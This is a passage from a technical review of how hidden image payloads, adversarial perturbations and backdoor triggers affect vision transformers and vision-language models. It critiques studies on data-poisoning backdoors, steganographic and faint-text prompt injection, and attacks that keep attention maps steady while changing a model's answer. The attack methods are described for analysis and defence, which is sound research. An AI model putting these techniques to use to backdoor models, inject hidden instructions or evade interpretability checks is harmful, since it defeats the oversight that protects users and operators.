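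The team then built one perturbation that both hides a picture and fools classifiers. They trained the hiding network with an extra loss term that rewarded misclassification, and limited the change to 10 steps per colour value. The perturbation changed the predictions of five CNNs on 85.0% to 95.8% of images, and the decoder still recovered the hidden picture with an average error of 9 to 14 steps. A payload can therefore also be an attack, but this one was trained to be, so the result doesn't show that payloads fool classifiers without such training. The perturbation is also strong, since changing every value by 10 steps gives a PSNR of only 28 dB.

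Another piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes once by how often the attack succeeded and once by how well the decoder recovered secrets. The two rankings had a cosine similarity of 0.74, which they took as a sign of a common cause. But because ranks are all positive, two random orderings of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 have an average cosine similarity of 0.75. Unless they subtracted the average rank first, a similarity of 0.74 indicates no relationship.

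Zhang and colleagues limit their high-frequency claim to universal perturbations. They cite earlier work showing that perturbations computed for a single image are not strictly high-frequency. The frequencies of ordinary adversarial noise depend on the model under attack.

### How much vision transformers depend on fine detail

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from Shao and colleagues, who computed a PGD attack and kept only its coarse or its fine part. The figures below are the percentages of images each model still classified correctly at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps.

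| Model | Clean | Coarse part only | Fine part only | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 | 0.9 |
| ViT-B/16 with convolutional front end | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1 | 75.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| ResNet50-swsl | 81.2 | 71.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

ViT-B/16 kept ten times as much accuracy as ResNet50-32x4d against the fine part, while the coarse part reduced the two models' accuracy by about the same amount. The hybrid that feeds the transformer ResNet output instead of raw patches lost most of this advantage. It classified more clean images correctly, but its accuracy against the fine part fell to 7.3%. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, its accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 39.8% for the plain ViT.

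T2T-ViT, which repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens before the main transformer layers, had the same weakness. A version with ten more transformer layers did slightly better, scoring 8.2% against the fine part. Shao and colleagues suggest that the added modules learn edges and lines, which help on clean images but are easy to disturb.

They support this with pictures of each model's early features, in which edges are easy to see for CNNs but hard to find for ViT-B/16. This comparison is less convincing because, to get feature maps of equal size, they enlarged the ViT's input to 1,792 by 1,792 pixels, eight times the normal width. Each 16-pixel patch then covers only a two-by-two-pixel area of the ordinary image, so an edge that would normally lie inside one patch is spread over several.

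The filtered attacks are also limited as evidence. The fine part still lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by about 42 points, twice as much as the coarse part, so the claim that it "depends little on high frequencies" holds only in comparison with CNNs. The fine block also contains 36 times as many coefficients as the coarse one. About a quarter of all coefficients, those that are coarse in one direction and fine in the other, belong to neither block. Most importantly, the team filtered the perturbation after computing it, and a search restricted to coarse waves from the start could have found a more harmful coarse perturbation.

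Other tests found a difference in the same direction. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) filtered fine detail out of ImageNet photographs and reports that CNNs rely more than ViTs on high-frequency texture. But training may explain much of this difference. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 photographs and recorded the error rate for each frequency. They compared ViT-L/16 with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with BiT, a much larger CNN with the same kind of large-scale pretraining as the ViT.

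| Error rate across frequencies | ResNet-50 | BiT | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 21.8% | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| Median | 40.4% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| 95th percentile | 63.6% | 24.9% | 15.1% |

Moving from the least harmful frequencies to nearly the most harmful ones raised error by 42 points for ResNet-50, 11 for BiT and 8 for ViT-L/16. Most of the gap between ResNet-50 and the ViT therefore disappears when the CNN is large and well trained. Pretraining didn't help in the same way against PGD. ResNet50-swsl, which was pretrained on 940 million images, classified only 2.2% of images correctly against the high-frequency part of the attack. An ordinary payload isn't designed to fool the classifier, so it resembles Paul and Chen's fixed waves more closely than it resembles PGD. Against those waves, the transformer has only a small advantage over a large, well-trained CNN.

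### Attacks on phase and low frequencies

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) suspected that standard attacks give ViTs an advantage over CNNs because much of the noise is in high frequencies, where CNNs are weakest. They therefore built attacks that alter an image's Fourier transform, which represents the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). They searched separately over pixel values, magnitudes and phases for changes that would raise the classification loss while keeping the squared change to the picture small, and compared the results at equal PSNR.

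Pixel attacks were the most effective against the two ResNets, and phase attacks were the most effective against ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. At strengths where most attacks succeeded, the transformers were more vulnerable than the ResNets to phase and magnitude attacks, but equally or less vulnerable to pixel attacks. Against weaker attacks, above 45 to 50 dB, some transformers were about as robust as the ResNets to changes in phase and magnitude. The LSB payload worked out earlier is in that range, at about 57 dB, but payloads near 40 dB are not.

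The phase attack changed mainly high frequencies on ResNet50 and mainly low frequencies on the other models. When Kim and colleagues restricted the attack to the highest frequency band, it became more effective against ResNet50 and much less effective against ViT-B. An unrestricted search can make every change that a restricted one can, so it should do at least as well. On ResNet50 it did worse, which means the search was not finding the best perturbations. Some of the differences between attacks may therefore reflect how easy each search was.

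In another experiment, the team combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of a second. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these composites to the class of the photograph that supplied the phases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet50. Almost none went to the class of the photograph that supplied the magnitudes. Phase largely determines where edges and outlines fall, so this is good evidence that ViT-B relies more on layout. The team also reports that ViT-B kept 85.6% accuracy after they cut all magnitudes by 90%, but this is the same as multiplying every pixel by 0.1. The result shows that the model can still classify dark pictures, and is little evidence of whether it uses the relative strengths of different waves.

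One transformer, DeiT-S, behaved more like a ResNet. It had been trained partly to imitate a CNN, and a version trained without that teacher was again most vulnerable to phase changes. The frequencies a model relies on therefore depend on its training as well as its architecture.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested the same idea by filtering whole images. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255, removed everything above a chosen frequency, and raised that limit step by step. CNNs were almost equally accurate on clean and attacked images when only low frequencies were kept. As the limit rose, their accuracy on attacked images climbed to about 40%, then fell to zero as the finer parts of the attack were restored. For ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, accuracy on clean and attacked images already differed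 by 10 to 20 points at low frequencies, and the decline began earlier. The same pattern appeared on two other datasets and with three other attacks.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the damage to ViTs comes from low and middle frequencies, and the damage to CNNs from middle and high frequencies. However, the images in all three datasets are only 32 or 64 pixels wide and must be enlarged for a standard ViT-B/16. Enlarging them moves the original detail towards lower frequencies, which might account for some of the difference between ViTs and CNNs.

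Paul and Chen's results fit poorly with both studies. Using DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, they found that the perturbations for ViT-B/16 spread over almost the whole spectrum, while those for ResNet-50 and BiT were concentrated in low frequencies. The studies differ in attack, models and image size, so it is unclear which of these explains the disagreement. Together, they support only the claim that high-frequency adversarial noise usually harms ViTs less than CNNs. No comparable advantage has appeared at low frequencies.

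### What attention averages, and what it leaves alone

Researchers often explain the ViT's lower sensitivity to fine detail by saying that self-attention is a low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies and lets low ones through. Self-attention has this effect because each output of an attention head is a weighted average of the values, and averaging makes tokens more alike.

Suppose three tokens have the values 3, 6 and 9, and each gives a weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.2 to each of the others. One round of attention turns them into 4.8, 6 and 7.2. A second round gives 5.52, 6 and 6.48. The average stays at 6, but each round shrinks the differences between tokens to 40% of their previous size.

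Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* that applying any softmax attention matrix repeatedly makes the differences between tokens vanish relative to the part that all tokens share, whatever the queries and keys. They call the shared part the direct-current component and everything else high frequency.

Real layers also have residual connections, which add the input back. In the example, one layer then produces 7.8, 12 and 16.2. The outer tokens originally differed from the average by 50%. After one layer, they differ by 35% with the residual connection and 20% without it. The connection keeps the differences from disappearing, though they still shrink relative to the average. Wang and colleagues also find that in the full model, residual connections, multiple heads and the MLP slow the loss but don't selectively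 restore high frequencies.

The proof describes a limit after many layers, and it promises much less about a single one. For one attention head, the team derived this bound, where HC is the high-frequency part, n the number of tokens, α the largest absolute attention score before the softmax, and ‖W_V‖ the most that the value matrix can stretch a vector:

size of HC after ≤ √( n·e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + n − 1) ) · ‖W_V‖ · size of HC before

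The square root is at least 1, so the bound guarantees shrinkage only if the value matrix shrinks vectors. With 197 tokens and no limit on the attention scores, the guarantee requires ‖W_V‖ to be below about 0.07.

A more basic problem is that these frequencies describe variation across tokens, whereas the frequency argument is about pixels. A checkerboard that alternates from one pixel to the next has the highest frequency an image can contain. Because a patch is 16 pixels wide, an even number, every patch contains the same checkerboard, which shifts every patch token by the same vector. The averaging in attention preserves this shared shift. A slow fade across a sky has a low pixel frequency, yet it makes the tokens differ. The averaging theorem therefore can't explain why a ViT would ignore fine pixel noise.

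Averaging does help against random payloads, because LSB changes shift each token independently, and an equal average of 196 independent shifts is typically 14 times smaller than a single shift. An attack can avoid this reduction by shifting many tokens in the same direction.

Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, measured how much information about pixel frequencies is available at different depths of two CLIP models and DINOv2. They divided the spectrum of each of 10,000 greyscale photographs into 12 bands, from coarse to fine, and calculated each band's share of the total energy. They then fitted a linear model to predict these shares from the vision models' internal vectors. The score is the correlation between predicted and true shares on photographs not used for fitting.

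| Stage | Average correlation over all bands |
|---|---|
| After the patch embedding | 0.26–0.42 |
| Middle layers | 0.71–0.76 |
| Last layer | 0.52–0.63 |

Every frequency band became easier to predict by the middle layers. The later decline, between 17% and 27%, was about equal across the spectrum. In the final step of DINOv2, where the CLS token replaces the average of the patch tokens, the loss was greatest at low to middle frequencies. These results don't fit the idea that attention simply removes fine detail, which should make the scores for the finest bands fall steadily with depth.

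The low scores at the start are better explained by the vector Kitessa and Zhao used at this stage than by their own interpretation, that the patch embedding acts as a low-pass filter. The vector is the average of all the patch embeddings, so it is a linear function of the pixels, while the energy in a band is quadratic in them. A linear model would therefore have trouble predicting that energy even if the individual tokens had lost nothing. In DINOv2, a patch has 588 colour values and a token has 768 numbers, so a token has room to keep everything in its patch.

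The experiment tests whether frequency information is easy to read out. A classifier could still make no use of that information, or its output could change too much in response to a small change in it. Even so, the results are strong evidence against the argument that ViTs are safe from fine perturbations because fine detail never reaches their deeper layers.

### Why an attacker can get around the weakness

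A low sensitivity to some frequencies limits an attacker only if the attacker has to use them. In a linear model, the effects of different frequency bands simply add up:

w·δ = w·δ_coarse + w·δ_middle + w·δ_fine

Suppose the correct class's logit is 4 points above the next highest. A fine perturbation that reduces this lead by 3 doesn't change the model's answer, and neither does a coarse one that reduces it by 2. Together they reduce it by 5, and the model gives the wrong answer. A ViT isn't linear, but the results of Shao and colleagues follow this pattern. ViT-B/16 classified 55.8% of images correctly against the coarse part of the attack and 33.4% against the fine part, but only 0.9% against the whole attack. The CNN's accuracy against the whole attack was practically the same, at 0.4%.

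The ViT's advantage at high frequencies therefore matters most when something other than the classifier determines the frequencies of the perturbation, as the hiding method does for a payload. A ViT would have some protection from high-frequency changes but no particular advantage against a watermark that its designer placed in low frequencies to survive editing.

### Filtering the input

If harmful signals were mostly fine detail, the operator of a model could remove them before classification by compressing the image, blurring it or rounding its colour values. These filters do erase fragile payloads, since a hidden message depends on its exact bits. They can still leave an attack in place because it depends only on the combined effect of many small changes.

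JPEG compression with a rounding step of 10 usually erases the LSB payload from the earlier example, which typically shifts a DCT coefficient by only 0.35. An attack that changes all 64 pixel values in a block by four levels, following the signs of the coarsest horizontal wave, would mostly survive because it shifts that wave's coefficient by 29, almost three rounding steps.

Blurring is just as selective. Replacing each pixel with the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood leaves a checkerboard with a ninth of its strength, but a wave that repeats every 32 pixels keeps 99%. Blurring also changes the last binary digits of the pixels unpredictably, which destroys an LSB message.

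Bit-depth reduction rounds colour values to fewer levels. Dropping the last binary digit deletes an LSB message and changes no value by more than one step. Dropping the last three digits leaves levels eight steps apart, but this may not remove an attack of four steps. If the original values are spread evenly between levels, raising them all by four pushes half of them over the next boundary, and each of those then rises by eight, so the average rise is still four. A ViT's patch embedding sums over hundreds of colour values, so the attack can keep much of its effect, with some rounding noise added. In flat areas, where many pixels have the same value, rounding may remove the change or double it.

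*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Deforges, 2021) found that filters that mainly reduce high frequencies do little to protect plain ViTs from attack. They work better on hybrid ViTs, which build in more local context. This would be expected if noise computed against a plain ViT contains more low frequencies, as Kim and colleagues later found for phase attacks. It also fits the filtered PGD results, in which the high-frequency part of the attack harmed the hybrids far more than the plain ViT.

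Filtering also protects CNNs only partly. Chen and colleagues suggest removing middle and high frequencies, but the best filter in their 2025 experiments still left about 60% of attacked CIFAR-10 images misclassified. The search for those attacks did not include the filter, but an attacker who knows about the filter can include it, as in the adaptive attacks described earlier.

Randomized smoothing is a form of input processing that comes with a guarantee. The version that Shao and colleagues tested adds strong random noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a trained denoiser and takes the class that the model predicts most often. If p_A is the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up, then no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the result:

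R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, 0.25 in these tests, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a bell curve. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is 0.32. In practice these probabilities are estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

The guarantee holds whatever a perturbation's frequency or purpose, so it applies to payloads. The LSB payload in the earlier example, spread over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, has an L2 size of about 0.54. At a radius of 0.6, Shao and colleagues certified correct answers for 34.3% of images with ViT-S/16 and 22.1% with ResNet50. So no message of that size, however the sender arranged it, could push the smoothed ViT's accuracy below about 34%. The difference between the models may be partly due to the denoiser, which was harder to train for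 ResNet50. A payload at 40 dB is much larger, with an L2 size of about 3.9. The largest radius tested was 0.9, and every model's certified accuracy was already zero there.

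## Models that have learned to respond to a hidden signal

The payloads discussed so far mostly had little effect, but the models had never been trained on them. If a faint pattern regularly accompanies one label in the training data, a model can learn to treat the pattern as evidence for that label. The pattern can then determine the model's answer, even though it is no easier to see than it was before training. Such a pattern is called a trigger, and the learned response is called a backdoor.

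### How training makes a faint pattern matter

A linear classifier is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose an attacker adds the same pattern δ to some training photographs and labels them all as class t. For each such photograph x, a training step changes the weights of class t by

Δw = η(1 − p)(x + δ)

Here η is the step size and p is the probability the model currently assigns to class t. Steps on photographs of other classes subtract ordinary image content back out of these weights, but those photographs don't contain δ, so the steps never subtract it and it accumulates.

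Let δ change every colour value of a 224 by 224 photograph by one step, which gives it an L2 size of 1.52. If the weight vector for class t has length 10 and is unrelated to δ, adding the pattern typically shifts the logit of t by about 0.04. Once training has added a component of 6.6 along δ, the same pattern shifts the logit by 10, enough to make t the predicted class for most photographs. The length of the weight vector has only grown from 10 to about 12. Clean photographs contain very little of a fine pattern like δ, so their logits hardly change and a test on clean images would not reveal the added component.

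A hidden message changes each image differently, so a linear model has no fixed δ to learn. A deeper network can still learn whatever the changes have in common.

### Steganographic triggers

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) describes an early backdoor attack that writes the trigger into the least significant bits of the image. Larger triggers were easier to implant but harder to keep invisible.

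In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) gave each poisoned image its own trigger. A trained encoder, built like StegaStamp, hid a short string in the image as noise adapted to the picture. The team poisoned 10% of the training images from 200 ImageNet classes, relabeled them as the target class and trained a ResNet-18. The network classified 99.5% of triggered test images as the target class. Its accuracy on clean images was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% for a network trained without poisoned images, which had an attack success rate of 0.0%. Poisoning 2% of the images was enough for a success rate above 95%.

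When the team added each image's trigger to a different photograph, the success rate fell to 23.3%, so the network had not simply memorised one overlay. On aligned photographs of faces, which are much more alike, the rate stayed at 98.1%. Images of pure random noise also activated the backdoor almost every time if the encoder had processed them, so the response doesn't depend on a recognisable object. It is less clear whether the network responded to the string or to the encoder's general style of noise. Hiding a different string with the same encoder would help to distinguish the two.

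"Invisible" overstates how well this signal was hidden. The average PSNR was 27.2 dB, equivalent to about 11 steps per colour value, and the largest changes were around 83 steps. Li and colleagues judged that the images still looked natural, but the signal was far stronger than the LSB payload, which had a PSNR of 57 dB. Both networks they tested were CNNs.

Several defences failed because they assume that all poisoned images share a trigger. Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. Once it had removed a fifth of the neurons, the success rate of a fixed blended trigger fell below 10%, while that of the image-specific trigger stayed above 95%. *GhostEncoder* (2023) extends image-specific triggers to image encoders trained without labels, where the poisoned images only need to carry the same hidden information. A classifier built on a backdoored encoder could inherit the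 backdoor even if its own training data were clean.

### The trigger as a direction inside a ViT

Evidence from ViTs fits the linear example surprisingly well. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) examined ViT-B/16 models with several kinds of backdoor, including Li and colleagues' design. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the internal vectors for clean images and those for triggered copies. This average, r, is a single direction that represents the trigger.

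Adding r to the tokens of clean images sent 93.7% of them to the target class, averaged over 33 models in which the backdoor worked reliably. The team then removed the direction from every matrix that writes into the residual stream:

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The edited matrices can no longer write anything along r̂. Average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The only attack that still worked was a pattern blended over whole images, on CIFAR-100. Success rates for all the others dropped below 5%.

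The edited models' accuracy on triggered images recovered only partly, though, to 64.7%. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to the trigger's distortion of the picture, which would be the kind of damage any perturbation can do.

For the steganographic trigger, changing only the CLS token began to work around layer 5 or 6, at similar layers across three datasets. Apparently the patch tokens carry the trigger first, and attention moves it into the CLS token about halfway through the network.

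Finding r requires the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have, so the team presents the edit as a diagnostic tool. They also propose a detector for some stealthy triggers, such as WaNet, which slightly warps the image. The detector inspects only the model's weights.

### A backdoor in the patches that already matter

Earlier backdoors made specifically for ViTs drew the model's attention to the trigger, which left an anomaly that defenders could look for. Wang, Wang and Jing (2025), in *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, avoided this by placing a faint trigger in the 24 of 196 patches that the model already attends to most. The trigger changes each colour value by at most 4/255, and the attacker optimises it together with the model. This attacker must control the whole training process and then publishes the finished model, whereas Li and colleagues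 assumed an attacker who can only slip images into a dataset.

| Model, on ImageNet | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 81.41% | 81.25% | 99.94% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.12% | 71.70% | 99.96% |
| DeiT-Small | 79.83% | 79.46% | 99.98% |
| DeiT-Base | 81.80% | 81.54% | 99.97% |

On DeiT-Base, the attack still succeeded 99.82% of the time with a limit of 2/255. Some of this success may not come from the backdoor. The attacker computes the trigger against the model, so the trigger is also an adversarial perturbation and might have fooled the model before any poisoning. Running the final trigger on the original model would measure that share.

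Wang and colleagues tested two defences that look for trigger patches. BDVT covers the most attended patch with a black square, and they extended it to cover more patches.

| Patches covered | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.54% | 99.97% |
| 4 | 81.35% | 99.80% |
| 8 | 81.02% | 99.26% |
| 16 | 77.53% | 85.18% |

The high success rates are unsurprising, because covering 16 patches leaves at least eight of the 24 trigger patches in view, and a version of the attack with only four trigger patches succeeded 99.76% of the time. It is more useful to know that the defence lost four points of clean accuracy before it made much difference to the attack.

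PatchDrop deletes random patches from an image 100 times and counts how often the predicted label changes. The method relies on labels changing more often for triggered images than for clean ones. Here it flagged only 1.7% to 3.8% of triggered images but 9% to 11% of clean ones, so the labels of triggered images were usually more stable. A detector that looks for unusual stability might do better against this attack, although the size of the improvement can't be estimated from these figures. A companion test that shuffles patches had no usable threshold.

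Both defences suit a trigger confined to a few conspicuous patches. Karayalçin and colleagues note that attention-based defences work well only against such triggers, so they do not work well against payloads spread over the whole image.

### Surviving, being used and being understood

A hidden signal can also pass through a model that nobody has poisoned. *StegGuard* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this to identify stolen image encoders. It keeps the owner's encoder fixed, trains one network to hide a 64-bit secret in a photograph, and trains another to recover the secret from the encoder's output vector.

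With a ViT-B encoder, 18% of the recovered bits were wrong, or about 12 of the 64. Guessing would do that well about once in four million attempts. If the errors are independent, roughly 20 bits of information get through. The error was close to 50% for separately trained encoders. For one of the encoders tested, changing a setting such as the batch size and retraining was enough to raise the error that far. These encoders may still preserve the secret, since a new extractor trained for them might find it.

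Ren and colleagues also trained the hiding network against the specific encoder, at a PSNR of 32.1 dB for ViT-B, so their result doesn't show that an ordinary LSB message would get through.

Steganalysis is less demanding than reading a payload, because a detector only has to tell whether an image contains one. The patch embedding of ViT-B/16 keeps almost all the information in a patch, so most of the payload's trace reaches the tokens, and a transformer trained on labeled cover and stego images can learn to use it. Like other steganalysis networks, transformer-based detectors typically filter out the visible content first. Attention then combines faint traces from distant regions.

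These cases support different claims, which call for different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The information survives | A separate decoder recovers it from the model's internal vectors |
| The model uses it | The output changes more than it does for meaningless noise of the same strength and frequency |
| The model understands it as a message | The output follows the content, even for messages absent from training |

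StegGuard shows that a hidden signal can survive a model's processing. A backdoored classifier also responds to its hidden trigger, but it has learned only one response and would not follow a new instruction encoded in the same way.

### Reports of hidden instructions

*Invisible Injections* (Pathade, 2025) makes the strongest of these claims, that vision-language models can extract and follow instructions hidden in images by steganography. Pathade tested eight models and reports an overall success rate of 24.3% at an average PSNR of 38.4 dB. Rates ranged from 14.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 36.8% for MiniGPT-4.

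| Method | Reported success |
|---|---|
| LSB with adaptive choice of pixels | 18.9% |
| DCT coefficients | 22.7% |
| Trained hiding network | 31.8% |
| All three combined | 24.3% |
| Visible text laid over the image | 8.2% |

The models probably could not read the LSB messages, because a secret key determines which pixels hold the bits and the models did not have it. Models also commonly resize images before encoding them, which scrambles the last binary digits. Yet the paper reports that LSB instructions succeeded 11.2% of the time after repeated compression, noise and scaling. Compression usually erases such a message, as the earlier arithmetic on JPEG showed, so something other than the message probably produced those successes.

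The models supposedly followed invisible LSB instructions more than twice as often as instructions in visible text, which is also odd. The paper describes the combined method as an improvement on the individual methods, but its rate of 24.3% is well below that of the hiding network alone and almost exactly the average of the three separate rates, 24.5%.

The scoring might explain some of this. Pathade measured success by semantic similarity and keyword matching, and the lowest level of success was a "subtle influence detectable through careful analysis". Benign control prompts had a false positive rate of 2.1%, but this control doesn't test the effect of random bits of the same strength. The trained hiding network is the most plausible of the methods, because Pathade says it was trained using features of the target models. Such a network could learn to produce adversarial perturbations that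 steer an open model without conveying a readable instruction.

The test of invisibility also contains a statistical error. Participants told original and altered images apart 54.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.4% to 57.0%. That interval excludes 50%, but the paper gives a p-value of 0.089 and concludes that participants did no better than chance.

A convincing test would hide many different instructions in images and check whether the outputs match each image's real instruction more often than they match instructions shuffled across the images. It would also include a version of each image with the same hidden bits in random order. Until someone runs such a test, the figures are poor evidence that any model decoded a payload.

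The same uncertainty applies to the reported defences. Median filtering reduced the attack success rate to 16.8%, smoothing to 14.2% and strong JPEG compression to 11.7%. Pathade uses a formula to calculate that four layers of defence together stop 73.4% of attacks, but entering the four separate rates into that formula gives 74.4%.

### Text too faint for people

Vision-language models read ordinary text in images, including some that can be hard for people to see. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, a Cisco study, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) measured how legibility affects this ability. They rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. The figures are the percentages of requests that each model complied with.

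| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel text | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8-pixel text | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10-pixel text | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 20-pixel text | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 20-pixel text, heavily blurred | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |
| Typed text, no image | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

Compliance rises steeply up to about 10 pixels and then levels off, and blur lowers it, as expected if the models read the letters. The rates also depend on how readily each model complies, which is why GPT-4o scores low even on clear text. The user's prompt told the models to obey the image, so the test doesn't measure whether faint text can override a user's instructions.

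Fading the letters has a similar effect. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) reports that text in an image changed the output of Qwen2.5-VL-72B as intended 49% of the time at 25% opacity and 90% of the time at full opacity. Three LLaVA-1.6 models never responded, even to fully opaque text. That makes Pathade's 34.7% for invisible instructions on an older LLaVA model harder to believe, although the tasks differ. Text at 25% opacity is faint but visible, since black letters on white would be 64 gray levels darker than their background.

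Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, altered images of degraded text to make models respond to the text. They used four public embedding models to search for a change that would bring each image's vector closer to the vector of the typed request. They selected 50 requests that GPT-4o and Claude had both obeyed as typed text but not as degraded images. After the change, Claude complied with 14 of the 50 heavily blurred requests (28%) and GPT-4o with 10%. Because the requests were selected for having failed as images, trying the unaltered images again might also have produced a few successes.

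The failures are more informative than the successes. With 6-pixel text, GPT-4o's failures to read the image fell from 35 to 10, while its refusals rose from 10 to 28 and it complied only once. A model generally has to recognise a request in order to refuse it, so GPT-4o was evidently getting more of the content. Claude's empty answers to blurred text fell from 39 to 14.

The images still contained traces of the letters, and the change was computed from the meaning of the text, so none of this involves decoding a payload in the steganographic sense. Blur of the strength used here leaves about 29% of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels, but under 1% in one that repeats every 10. Word shapes could therefore survive blurring that removes individual strokes.

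SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* describes the altered text as too degraded for a human to read. Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels*, a blog post that shares its title with the earlier study, states that the change does not make the text more legible to people. But the study reports no test with human readers or with optical character recognition (OCR), the software that conventional filters use to extract text. The change could reach 32 steps per colour value, eight times the limit Wang and colleagues set for their trigger, and would probably be visible on a white background.

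Running the same search on a blank image would help explain the effect. If the models still responded to the request, the perturbation alone must have conveyed it, and an OCR filter would have no letters to find. If they responded only when blurred letters were present, the perturbation probably helped them read those letters, and a filter with a better text reader might catch them too. Balakrishnan and Mendapara did not test their images against detection-based defences.

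## Attention maps and attention regularisation

An attention map shows how much weight a ViT gives each patch of an image. People use these maps to check whether a model based its answer on the right part of the image, and some defences train models to keep their attention steady when the input changes. Both assume that a hidden change which alters the answer will also disturb the attention. This often holds for ordinary attacks, but an attacker who takes the map into account can change the answer without disturbing the attention.

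### Attention rollout

*[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) lists the common ways to draw an attention map. Raw attention uses only the last layer's weights. By that layer, each token contains information from other patches, so a high weight on a token doesn't mean that its own patch mattered. Attention rollout accounts for this mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers.

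Let A_l be the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over its heads, and I the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged. A common version of rollout computes:

Ã_l = ½(A_l + I)

R = Ã_L · … · Ã₂ · Ã₁

The identity matrix represents the residual connection. The CLS row of R has one weight per patch, and arranging these weights in the 14 by 14 grid gives the map.

Take a model with two layers, a CLS token and two patches, A and B. In the second layer, the CLS token gives a weight of 0.2 to itself, 0.8 to A and nothing to B. In the first layer, its weights were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and A divided its attention equally between A and B. Raw attention gives B no importance at all. The CLS row of the rollout is

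0.6 × (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.4 × (0, 0.75, 0.25) = (0.36, 0.48, 0.16)

so B gets a weight of 0.16, because A and the CLS token had already taken in some of its content.

For a given image, rollout gives the same map for every class. *Protego* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses a variant that multiplies the attention by gradients, which makes the map specific to a class. Another common method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the score of a class and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the inputs that contributed to it.

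How faithfully these maps describe a ViT is uncertain even on clean images. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, 2024) found that the original forms of forward attention-based methods, a family that includes rollout, perform poorly on ViTs, mainly because of how they combine layers. It proposes skipping the first few layers.

### Steady maps with wrong answers

Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the MLP blocks, so a change can affect the output without affecting the map. In the three-token example from the first section, token 1 had attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the first entry of its output was 2.79. If a hidden change raised the value of token 3 from 10 to 30 but left its key alone, the weights would stay the same and the output would rise to 4.59. Conversely, if all three tokens had the same value, shifting attention between them would not change the output.

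In a full model, the altered output feeds into the attention of later layers, so the attention map would usually change slightly. An attacker can look for a perturbation that keeps this change small. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) introduced attacks that mislead a classifier and its interpretation tool together, and suggested that they are possible because the tool only partly captures the classifier's behaviour.

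*Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) presents AdViT, such an attack on ViTs. Its loss is low when the model predicts a wrong class and the interpretation map stays close to that of the original image. The paper tests AdViT with two interpretation tools. One combines LRP with gradients and multiplies the results across layers, much as rollout does. The other, IA-RED², scores each patch and drops those below a threshold, such as 0.5, from the later layers.

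AdViT caused a misclassification every time, whether it had full access to the model or could only query it. The models' confidence in the wrong class reached 98% with full access and 76% with queries alone. In the query-only setting, the attack starts from images computed on a substitute model and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which mutates candidates and keeps the best. Abdukhamidov and colleagues report that the maps stayed very similar to the originals throughout. One such image is enough to show that a steady map does not guarantee a correct answer. The correlation above 0.85 that Shukri and colleagues found between attention maps for clean and stego images is therefore weak evidence of safety, whatever its reference value.

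### Maps that move to the wrong place

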